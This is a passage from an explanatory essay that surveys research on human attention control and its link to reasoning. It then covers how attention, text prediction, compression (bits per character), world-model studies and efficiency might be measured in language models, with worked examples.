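Here r is the reliability of each score and c is the correlation between them. In the flanker task, r is typically about 0.9 and c about 0.8, so the difference between the scores has a reliability of only 0.5, meaning half of its variation is noise. If r fell to 0.8, the reliability of the difference would be zero. In an influential study of 220 students who took nine tests meant to measure attention control, most of the correlations between the tests were below 0.20.

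The Engle laboratory responded by dropping the subtraction. In its revised flanker task, the person must answer before a deadline, which gets shorter when they do well and longer when they make mistakes. Their score is the shortest deadline at which they can maintain a set level of accuracy.

### How closely attention goes with reasoning

Burgoyne and colleagues analysed test results from 399 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the wider Atlanta area. The participants had taken four tests of attention control, three of working memory, three of fluid intelligence, and three of hearing, in which they compared the pitch, loudness or duration of sounds. The researchers used latent variables, which estimate what several tests of the same ability have in common and leave out most of the noise in any single test.

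All the abilities correlated positively with each other, with an average correlation of 0.66. The researchers then calculated how strongly the abilities still correlated after removing the part of each that attention control predicted.

| Pair of abilities | Correlation | Correlation after accounting for attention control |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory and fluid intelligence | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Fluid intelligence and hearing | 0.58 | −0.13 (could be chance) |
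| Working memory and hearing | 0.38 | −0.48 |

The variation shared by working memory and fluid intelligence fell from 49% to 14%. In a separate model with a general factor, attention control was almost identical to *g*, with a correlation of 0.98. The other abilities had correlations with *g* of 0.72 to 0.81.

The negative figure in the last row suggests a problem with the model. Attention control had a correlation of 0.83 with hearing and at least 0.70 with working memory. If attention control were the only link between hearing and working memory, the two should correlate by at least 0.83 × 0.70, or 0.58. They correlated by only 0.38, so the model needs something else that lowers their correlation. Burgoyne and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

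The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. None of them measured knowledge or vocabulary, and Burgoyne and colleagues accept that attention control might be less central if some had. The researchers had tried ten attention tests on the same group of people and kept the four that performed best, which could make the results look better than they would in a new group.

Later results from the same laboratory fit that suspicion in one respect. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and measurement of attention control*, tested more than 600 people in two studies, one online and one in the laboratory. The flanker task with a deadline, one of the four tests used in the 2022 analysis, barely correlated with most other tests of ability in either study, and the researchers left it out of their main analyses.

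The evidence for the broader finding was stronger. In the online study, working memory and fluid intelligence correlated at 0.63. Accounting for attention control reduced this to 0.24 with one set of attention tests and 0.40 with another, though the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Attention control therefore seems to explain only part of the link. An earlier study by Nash Unsworth and others found that attention control, short-term storage and retrieval from long-term memory each explained a separate part of it.

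### Is attention control one ability?

The second set of attention tests in the 2023 studies was three new 90-second games, the "Squared" tasks, in which people earn points for quick, accurate answers. In the laboratory study, scores on these games correlated with one another at 0.50 on average, compared with 0.22 for four older attention tests. Burgoyne and colleagues take this as evidence of a single ability that researchers can now measure reliably. Scores on the games also accounted for 75% of the variation in people's ability to handle several tasks at once, such as monitoring displays while doing arithmetic.

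Klaus Oberauer, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, doubts that such scores measure attention. In *The Meaning of Attention Control*, he defines attention as selecting some mental representations for priority, and attention control as the ability to prioritize those that matter for the person's current goal. Someone can score highly on a quick game because they process everything quickly, without being especially good at attention control.

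He illustrates the difference with three imaginary people, whose minds take in relevant and distracting information at different rates.

| Person | Rate for relevant information | Rate for distracting information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

Carla responds faster than Anna to a target shown alone, but she has no better control of her attention. Ben has the best control because he favours relevant information the most. A score for overall speed and accuracy would be a misleading measure of control because Carla's faster responses would raise her score.

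Oberauer therefore wants researchers to keep comparing a condition that has strong distractors with one that has weak distractors or none. He thinks difference scores have low reliability because the tasks mostly measure something other than attention control. If people's scores on hard and easy flanker trials are highly correlated, attention control contributes little to either score.

He simulated 1,000 people to show what happens when researchers stop subtracting. Each person's score on a hard task combined attention control, other abilities weighted twice as heavily as attention control, and noise.

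| Score | Correlation with attention control | Correlation with other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task alone | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Hard minus easy, if the easy task needs no attention control | 0.57 | 0 |
| Hard minus easy, if the easy task needs some | 0.27 | 0 |

The last row covers the case where easy trials also need attention, so subtracting them removes part of what researchers want to measure. This makes the difference score a worse measure of attention control, but the score still contains only attention control and noise, and averaging many tests reduces the noise. With ten pairs of tasks like those in the middle row, the averaged difference would have a correlation of about 0.91 with attention control. Averaging the ten hard tasks alone would give only 0.44 if the same other abilities affected all of them.

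These numbers come from assumptions that Oberauer calls somewhat optimistic, and real distractors often have much smaller effects. People are so good at ignoring most irrelevant things that there is little variation to measure. Distractors distract people most when they are related to the task. In the Stroop task, people name a word's ink colour, and the word "blue" in red ink slows them down. A colour word that is not one of the possible answers causes only about half as much interference.

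If the Squared tasks measured resistance to distraction, scores on trials with conflicting information should correlate more strongly with other abilities than scores on trials without it. Burgoyne and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 2023 online study and found the evidence inconclusive. The high correlations among the three Squared tasks could come partly from their shared format, since all of them reward fast answers under time pressure.

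A better measure may be possible. Edward Vogel and others showed people two red bars and two blue bars and asked them to remember only one colour. They recorded a brain signal that grows with the number of items in working memory, and calculated how well each person filtered out the other colour:

F = (signal for four targets − signal for two targets and two distractors) / (signal for four targets − signal for two targets)

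Suppose the signal is 10 for four targets and 6 for two. If two targets with two distractors also give 6, the distractors add nothing and F is 1. If they give 10, the person has stored the distractors too and F is 0. A signal of 7 gives an F of 0.75. Oberauer suggests calculating a similar index from people's memory scores, which researchers have rarely done.

There is good evidence that these test scores are linked to fluid intelligence, but much weaker evidence that they measure little besides attention control. This matters a lot for the prediction definition, because people who process everything faster would tend to predict better without being any better at selecting what to attend to.

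### Cause or overlap

Even a perfect test of attention control would not show whether attention control causes the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests, known as the positive manifold. Process overlap theory, proposed by the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, explains these correlations without a single general ability. According to the theory, every mental test requires some general processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or resisting interference, and others specific to words, numbers or shapes. Scores correlate because the tests require overlapping sets of general processes.

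Suppose, as a simplified example, that ten independent processes contribute equally to a person's score on each test, and that two tests share four of these processes. The scores will correlate at 0.4 because of this overlap alone, although no single ability lies behind both. A statistician who analysed many such tests would still find a general factor.

In the actual theory, the general processes also act as a bottleneck. Someone with an excellent vocabulary may fail a reading test because they cannot stay focused on a long passage, while someone who focuses easily is more likely to fail because they don't know the words. General processes should therefore matter less among more able people, as Spearman suggested.

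The Engle laboratory agrees with much of this and proposes maintenance and disengagement as two of the general processes, but it disagrees about *g*. Kovacs and Conway treat *g* as a summary of the correlations, like an average, so in their view it cannot cause them. Burgoyne and colleagues reply that if general processes cause the correlations, a model can reasonably show *g* as a cause. They also find it odd that Kovacs and Conway treat fluid intelligence as real and *g* as only a summary, when the two are often almost perfectly correlated.

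Statistical modelling cannot settle this, as Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge. Their model in which attention control predicts the other three abilities fits the data exactly as well as the model that only lists the correlations, because both contain the same information in a different arrangement. A model with fluid intelligence as the cause would fit just as well.

Some other findings bear on why working memory is related to reasoning. If working memory helped simply by providing storage, it should matter most for matrix problems with a lot to remember. Burgoyne and colleagues found that the relationship between working memory and performance did not get stronger as the problems demanded more storage. Another team found that people who were better at filtering did better on problems that required them to pick out the relevant features. But as of 2022, Burgoyne and colleagues knew of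 no experiment that had directly tested the role of maintenance and disengagement in Raven's Matrices.

### Capacity without a known limit

None of this research depends on a fixed limit on how much the mind can process. González de la Torre and colleagues report that the search for such a limit has failed. They describe an alternative called biased competition, developed by the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan, in which things in a person's surroundings compete to control what the person does. A loud noise can win because it produces a strong response in the brain, while the person's goals and expectations give other things an advantage. Attention is the outcome of many such competitions, so there is no central supply of it to run out.

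In Oberauer's similar account, control depends on how strongly a person's current goal influences the competition. But he also accepts that attention has a limited capacity, and cites experiments in which people do worse when they watch two streams of images instead of one. Critics of fixed capacity interpret the same kind of result as interference between tasks. Both sides agree that performance falls, so it is hard to tell from these experiments which side is right.

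If dividing attention between two tasks took a special skill, some people who did well on each task alone would do badly on both together, and some who did badly on each alone would do well on both. According to Oberauer, the evidence so far suggests instead that a single ability determines performance in both conditions. There is better evidence that capacity (how much a system can handle) is different from control (how well it ignores what is irrelevant), so a good test should measure them separately.

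### Why transformer attention does not guarantee selection

A transformer's ability to ignore irrelevant text depends on the match scores it computes for earlier tokens. To turn these scores into weights, the network usually raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so every earlier token gets some weight, however small.

In this invented example, one token is relevant and scores 5 points higher than every other token, so it gets about 148 times as much weight as any one of them. It gets 60% of the total weight among 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000, because the small weights add up. Training can solve the problem by widening the gap, and a gap of 9.6 points would restore the relevant token to 60%. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the network will learn a wide enough gap for texts longer or more cluttered than those in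 its training.

Text that resembles the answer is harder to ignore than random filler. Suppose a message says that Ana's train leaves at 9:40 and her brother's at 9:15, and someone asks when Ana leaves. Both times fit the question in most respects. If the right time scores only 1 point higher, the wrong one still gets 27% of the weight they share. A transformer repeats this operation in many successive layers, and later layers can correct earlier ones, so weight on the wrong time doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. For the same reason, nobody can judge how well a model selects information by looking at a single set of weights.

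Training may also lead models to use irrelevant information. People seldom put useless facts in a question, so a model can predict human writing better by treating every fact as relevant. Doing so causes mistakes on a test that deliberately includes useless facts.

Computation also limits how much text a transformer can process, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. Developers therefore set a maximum length, called the context window. A program whose text exceeds the window during a long task has to delete, summarise or search the earlier parts. Choosing what to keep is selection in the psychologist's sense, and it may happen in the software around the transformer.

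### Testing three kinds of attention in machines

In their framework for measuring AI, Burnell and colleagues divide attention into three parts. Capacity is the amount of information a system can focus on at once. Selective control is the ability to focus on what matters for the current goal and ignore the rest. Stimulus-driven attention is the ability to notice new stimuli or changes that need a response. They give no scores for any model, and they list attention among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

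Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle held a contest in 2026 to fill some of those gaps. As Burnell and colleagues announced, entrants had from March 17 to April 16 to design tests of attention or any of four other abilities and try them on leading models, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on June 1. The prizes were for test design, so a winning entry would not by itself show that any model has good attention. A useful test of attention would have to separate it from general ability, which has proved difficult even in people.

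The size of a model's context window is a poor measure of its attention capacity, because it shows how much text the model can accept, not how much it can use at once. A model might find any single sentence in a long book but fail to combine eight facts from different chapters. An examiner could measure capacity by keeping the length of the text constant and varying the number of facts each question requires.

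Longer tasks also give a system more chances to make a mistake. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if every answer is right. This is harder than a single addition but requires no more skill at arithmetic. A model that gets each addition right 98% of the time will get all ten right 82% of the time, and a hundred right only 13% of the time. An examiner should attribute a fall in accuracy to limited capacity only if it is larger than this kind of calculation predicts.

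Human memory tests do not transfer well to AI systems either. Zhou and colleagues count "working memory" among the psychological concepts that are not very insightful for AI systems. In a written version of the symmetry span task, for instance, the locations would stay in the model's context window, where the model could still access them, while a person has to remember them.

**Selective control.** The simplest test adds irrelevant text to a question and measures how much accuracy falls. But accuracy might fall just because the text is longer. Oberauer's rule about comparing conditions suggests adding neutral filler to one version of the question and the same amount of plausible distractors to another. The invented results below show why this comparison matters.

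| Version of the question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 95% | 75% |
| Long text with neutral filler | 90% | 74% |
| Long text with plausible distractors | 70% | 72% |

Model A loses 5 points because of the length and another 20 because of the distractors. Model B loses 1 and 2 points, respectively. B has better selective control, although it knows less and answers fewer short questions correctly. The two models would score nearly the same on a benchmark that used only the last version, so their scores would not show this difference.

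An examiner can test whether position affects accuracy by putting the same relevant sentence at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the same text. The content and length don't change, so any difference in accuracy must come from the position. A system that selected by relevance alone would do equally well in all three places.

Burnell and colleagues also include sustained attention and shifting attention under selective control. An examiner could test sustained attention by checking whether a model makes errors more often late in a long series of equally difficult questions. To test shifting attention, the examiner could change the goal halfway through a task, so that information the model had rightly ignored becomes relevant.

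Oberauer also requires that attending to the distractor be plainly useless, because otherwise a distracted person might be behaving sensibly. A model might likewise be responding sensibly if it treats every fact in a question as relevant. An examiner could run the test with and without a warning that some of the text is irrelevant. If the warning restores most of the lost accuracy, the model could ignore the distractors but had wrongly treated them as part of the task. If accuracy stays low, poor selection of relevant information is a better explanation.

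Tools also make the result harder to interpret. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole AI system, including its tools, and giving people in the comparison the same tools. A system that finds the right passage with a keyword search may never read the distractors. Searching is a good way to select text, but the score would then be weak evidence of how well the underlying model ignores irrelevant text it has read.

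**Stimulus-driven attention.** Too much focus can be as harmful as too little. Burnell and colleagues describe a balance between avoiding distraction and staying alert to unexpected changes. For example, a program summarising a company's accounts should ignore an advertisement, but if it finds a note saying that one file is out of date, it should stop and look for the new version.

A test needs both relevant and irrelevant interruptions. If half are relevant, a program that ignores them all and a program that responds to them all will each be right 50% of the time. Only a program that tells the two kinds apart can do better. If every interruption were irrelevant, a program that ignored them all would get full marks, even though it would miss the note about the file.

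### Whether the human link carries over

The correlations found in people do not automatically apply to machines, because they describe differences among people with broadly similar brains. AI models differ in size, design, training data and the amount of computation they use. A larger model with more training may do better on every kind of test, so attention and reasoning scores could be strongly correlated across models even if better attention did nothing to improve reasoning. Comparing models of similar size and training would help, but as in the human studies, a correlation would still not show that better attention causes better reasoning.

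People and language models are also distracted by different things. A person trying to work may look at their phone because they care about their messages. A language model is distracted mainly by the text it is processing, including text it has written itself. Disengagement therefore has a close counterpart in language models. A model that has tried a wrong solution may still have it in its context window, and an examiner could compare its next attempt with that of a fresh copy whose context does not include the mistake.

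Researchers could also run an experiment on AI models that they could not run on people. They would make two copies of one model, then train one copy further on questions with distractors and the other for the same amount on the same questions without them. They would then ask both copies for probabilities on unfamiliar kinds of problem, with and without distractors, and compare their log loss.

If the first copy did better only with the kinds of distractor it had trained on, it would have learned a narrow skill. If it did better with new kinds of distractor but not on clean problems, selection would be a general skill that helps when there is too much information. That result would be enough to support the prediction definition, which is about those situations. The Engle laboratory's theory also implies that the first copy should do better on clean problems that take several attempts, because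 it would abandon failed attempts sooner.

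## How well language models predict text

A language model is easy to score by its predictions, because developers first train it to predict the next token of human writing. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training reduces its log loss on the actual next token. A researcher can calculate the same loss on text the model has never seen, without writing questions or marking answers.

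### From probabilities to bits per character

Average loss per token is an unfair way to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. In an invented example, two models predict the sentence "The kettle boiled". The first divides it into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/16, 1/1,024 and 1/4, for a total loss of 4 + 10 + 2 = 16 bits. The second splits "kettle" in two and gives its four tokens probabilities of 1/16, 1/512, 1/2 and 1/4. Its total loss is also 16 bits, but its average is 4 bits per token, compared with 5.3 for the first model.

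Bits per character (BPC) removes this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters:

BPC = (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of characters)

Both models score 16/17, or about 0.94, bits per character. A plain text file uses 8 bits per character, so either model could compress the sentence to about 12% of its size.

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and so on to the end of the text. It then stores a binary fraction that identifies the final slice. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the four letters AIXI. The letter A leaves the slice from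 0 to 0.45, the letter I narrows it to 0.09 to 0.36, and after all four letters the code is 0101010. Predictable text leaves a wider final slice, which takes fewer binary digits to identify.

Delétang and colleagues used this method to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image fragments and recorded speech. Their largest model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

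| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The small transformer had trained on a tenth of the same Wikipedia file. It predicted the rest well, but its predictions for images and sound were so bad that using them to compress the data more than doubled its size. Chinchilla had also trained mainly on text, yet it beat the programs designed for images and sound by picking up patterns from the beginning of each fragment, without further training. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model trained on text can predict other kinds of data, which is generality under the prediction definition.

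### Counting the model

The percentages in the table leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and one gigabyte of Wikipedia compressed with it are together about 140 times as large as the original text. The gzip program takes up a few kilobytes at most. If the compression rates stayed the same, Chinchilla would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text before it saved any space compared with gzip.

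Log loss is enough to compare accuracy, but a score meant to penalise memorisation must also count the model's size. Delétang and colleagues found that, by that measure, each amount of text has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save by compressing the text further.

The sender and receiver can instead start with identical untrained networks and train them on the text as it arrives. The package then needs to include only the training program and the coded text. This method penalises a network for learning slowly rather than for being large, but it takes a lot of computation because both sides must train a network.

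A program's score also depends on how much earlier text it can consult. LZMA2, another general-purpose program, compressed the whole Wikipedia file to 23.0% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. When Delétang and colleagues cut the file into pieces of 2,048 bytes, which left little earlier text to consult, LZMA2 compressed it only to 50.0%, slightly worse than gzip's 48.1%.

### Compression and benchmark scores

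In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models with lower bits per character (BPC) also do better on benchmarks. They compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they collected at least 98 million characters of web pages, code or mathematics papers, using recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on. They limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a model that can see more of the earlier text has an advantage.

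The correlation between average BPC and average benchmark score was −0.93, and within each of the three areas it was about −0.95. The correlations are negative because a lower BPC means better prediction. A straight line fitted to the results predicted a model's average benchmark score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. All these models were base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text, so much of their ability to answer questions and write programs must have come from learning to predict.

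Some models did better on benchmarks than expected from their BPC. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics results because a separate test suggested that they had seen some of the benchmark questions in training. BPC is harder to inflate in this way because researchers can measure it on newly collected text.

The correlation depends on the type of text, however. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared scores on mathematics benchmarks with BPC on ordinary web pages, or scores on general knowledge benchmarks with BPC on program code. A low BPC on one kind of text therefore does not measure general intelligence, and an examiner would need to test many kinds and report each result.

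Later work has qualified the straight-line relationship. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming comparison with several newer models and found no clear correlation, partly because of formatting errors. On one benchmark, the marking program could extract no code from 136 of a small model's answers. The researchers therefore trained every model briefly on up to 4,995 correctly formatted examples, which reduced that number to one. They also used a wider set of tasks, including explaining and repairing programs.

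After these changes, BPC had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. In a logarithmic relationship, equal drops in BPC multiply the score by the same factor, so if a drop of 0.05 bits raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next drop of 0.05 raises it to 45%. Xuyang and colleagues report a smaller error for the logarithmic curve (0.057) than for a straight line (0.115), but taking logarithms changes the scale of the errors, so these figures do not show which fits better. The fit was worse for individual tasks than for their average.

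*Compression Hacking* (2025) ranks models by a measure of compression based on their internal representations and compares this ranking with one based on benchmark scores. The two rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 within families of similar models but at only 0.445 across all the models. A corrected version of the measure raised the overall correlation to 0.917. The result shows that some measures of compression mainly reflect a model's size, but it does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who used a different measure, BPC.

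BPC is also useful only on text the model has not memorised. Even an ideal predictor cannot foresee everything a writer will say, so each text has a minimum average loss, called its entropy. According to a proof in *Know Your Limits* (2025), training a model until its loss on the training text falls below this minimum makes it worse at predicting new text.

### After reinforcement learning

Most of the AI systems people use have been through further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. Huang and colleagues excluded models with further training because such models no longer predict arbitrary text, only replies to requests. Xuyang and colleagues also studied models before this stage. The correlations therefore say little about current leading systems. Reinforcement learning could make a model better at mathematics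 and worse at predicting web pages, in which case its benchmark scores and its BPC would move in opposite directions. (Forecasting questions suit these models better, because they ask for a probability directly.)

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for accurate predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes training a small language model to predict what its environment will look like after its next action. This training improved the model's results in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in τ² Bench, which simulates customer service. A control run used the same data and amount of training but rewarded the model only for correct formatting. From this comparison, the researchers concluded that the gains came from learning to predict.

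*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation. In two text environments, the researchers trained models to predict the wrong observations, taken from other points in the same environments. These models predicted 15.3% to 61.6% less accurately than models trained on the true observations, but they kept substantial gains on the tasks. Trained models also considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often than the original model. In VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, even training with random rewards led to a 14.3% increase in the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

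The two results may be compatible. A model that already writes in the correct format gets nearly the same reward every time in the control run, so the training may hardly change it. Wrong targets and random rewards do change it, and may make it explore more. The control run would then rule out extra data and better formatting as explanations, but not the side effects of training. Until someone separates these effects, an agent's success at tasks is weak evidence that it predicts its environment well.

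### People against models

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how well people predict English. He had them guess the next letter of a text until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses they needed. A person who usually needs only one guess must be putting most of the probability on the right letter. With 100 letters of context, his estimate was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Chinchilla's result on Wikipedia equals 0.66 bits per character, but the comparison is rough because the texts and alphabets differ.

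*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compares humans and language models on text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One experiment measured accuracy, the share of tokens guessed correctly at the first attempt. Another measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that a predictor is as uncertain as one choosing among eight equally likely tokens. People did worse on both measures than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which are tiny by current standards.

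Perplexity is hard to measure in people because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. An experimenter can instead show someone the real next token and a wrong one, ask how much more likely one is than the other, and repeat this with other wrong tokens. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the experimenter can estimate the real token's probability from these ratios.

A person who predicts text well may still have a high loss because they misjudge tiny probabilities. For example, someone who rates the right token as 1,000 times more likely than each of 49,999 wrong ones gives it a probability of only about 2%, a loss of 5.7 bits. This cannot fully explain the models' advantage, because people also did worse on accuracy, which requires no probability estimates. People's lack of practice at guessing tokens, some of which are only parts of words, may explain more of it.

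These results count against measuring intelligence by text prediction alone. GPT-2-large beats people at predicting web pages, but it cannot reliably follow a page of instructions or plan a journey. Average log loss can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 bits lower than a person's on each of 99 ordinary tokens, but 5 bits higher on one token that gives the answer to a problem. The model's total loss is 4.9 bits lower, even though it did much worse on the only token that required reasoning.

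*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may also predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they can do this while still planning poorly. It distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier text. When it writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Even a low error rate can therefore spoil a long answer, just as it can spoil a long series of additions. The paper attributes some failures to how models learn in training, not only to mistakes that build up during writing.

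A defender of the prediction definition can reply that web text is only one kind of situation, and that GPT-2-large would do badly at predicting others, such as the result of a plan or the answer to a new problem. That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up BPC on ordinary text as a measure of general intelligence.

### Orbits without gravity

A system can also predict well for the wrong reasons. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress information, but the stenographer's shorthand does not help anyone predict the movements of the planets. The paper concludes that compression alone does not determine what a system understands, because compression may reflect the structure of the world or only the structure of the records.

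Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which predicted them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

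The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

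To find out what rule the model was following, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the model's force predictions for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended only on a mass, not on distance. Predictions from a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, led to Newton's law every time. The data were therefore sufficient for a system that represented the situation correctly to recover the law.

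No model could work out the force on a planet from positions alone, because a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. Light and heavy planets follow the same orbit around a much heavier star. But in the experiment with formulas, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the training data. A model that used Newton's law could have worked out the effect of the unknown masses from those two values and calculated the other forces from distance.

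Researchers found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The models seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict the next move.

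Although the transformer had not learned the whole board, what it had learned from predicting moves was useful in another test. Models were trained to identify which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one given the same training on this task but no earlier training.

### Replies to the orbit study

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each position coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and when Liu and colleagues examined the trained model, they found that it had learned this only roughly. A model that represents distance inaccurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

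They then trained transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding small random errors to the inputs so that the models would learn to recover from their own mistakes. They also varied how many earlier positions each model could use. To find out what a model had learned, they tested how accurately a simple linear formula could estimate various quantities from its internal activity.

| Positions the model could see | Fit for forces | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
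|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A fit of 1 is perfect. The model with a long view had fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and the model with a short view had calculated forces, as Newton did. Over short time steps, the reason is simple:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's movement in a straight line. Acceleration, which depends on the force, bends the path away from that line. A model given only two positions must estimate the acceleration to predict accurately, but with 100 positions it can continue the curve.

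The model given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors. A prediction test on these orbits would therefore rank the Keplerian model above the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a good model of the world. They suggest that the Newtonian model would do better in unfamiliar situations, but describe this as speculation. If they are right, a broad enough prediction test would reverse the ranking, and the plain definition would still hold.

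The experiment gives some support to the idea that limiting information can improve what a system learns. But the researchers imposed the limit, and they chose two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. A system with good selective attention would have to discover for itself that two positions were enough. The test was also easier than the original in that every planet orbited a star of the same mass.

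*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes a different objection, that adapting a model to test it can corrupt the physics it has already learned. Training a model to predict forces changes its parameters, so a poor result might reflect damage done by the test. Reading quantities from an unchanged model avoids this problem. However, Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can contain information without using it, and that people use models by adapting them to new tasks.

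Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, without labelling them as forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The models' training data had covered Newton's law, so the test measured whether they would recognise an unlabelled case of it. It covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

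### Accuracy for a given cost

If the score accounts for limited resources, a model's accuracy has to be compared with the resources it uses. The simplest measure is accuracy per parameter. Delétang and colleagues compressed the Wikipedia file to 10.2% of its size with a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, and to 8.9% with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, so Llama 2 was more accurate per parameter. The full Chinchilla, with ten times as many parameters as the smaller version, compressed the file to 8.3%, which is less than a fifth smaller than the smaller version's result.

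A parameter count doesn't show how long a model works on each answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures reasoning efficiency by the number of tokens a model generates, but warns that tokens are not equivalent to computation, time, energy or money. The efficiency ranking of ten models on the paper's main test correlated at 0.81 with their ranking on school mathematics problems but only 0.36 with their ranking on logic puzzles, so a model that is efficient on one kind of problem may not be efficient on another.

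One model can take less computation to train than another but more to run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running a model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose the two models below predict equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 7 billion |
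| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Operations for training | 5.9 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token in use | 140 billion | 14 billion |

Model A is cheaper to train, but Model B is ten times cheaper to run. Once each has processed 2 trillion tokens for its users, Model B is cheaper overall. But if Model B needs 15 times as many tokens as Model A to reason to an answer, each answer costs 50% more, and Model A is cheaper overall. A formula such as CPR-IE can give either model the higher score, depending on which of these costs the examiner enters.

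If a child hears 20,000 words a day, they will have heard 73 million by the age of ten. Model A has the same size and amount of training text as Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. That is about 14,000 times as many words as the child hears. The child is far more efficient by this measure, although the model learns many more facts and languages. The child also sees, touches, asks questions and chooses what to pay attention to, so a word count leaves out most of the information a child receives.

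The comparison is less one-sided for energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 1,750 kilowatt-hours in ten years. If a computer performs 200 billion useful operations per joule, training Model A takes about 820,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly 500 times as much. But at the same rate, the trained model uses about 1 joule per word, while the brain of someone speaking 150 words a minute uses about 8 joules per word. These are rough estimates, and computers often run less efficiently when they generate text. The brain is also doing much else at the same time, such as controlling breathing and balance.

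## Forecasts of real events as a test

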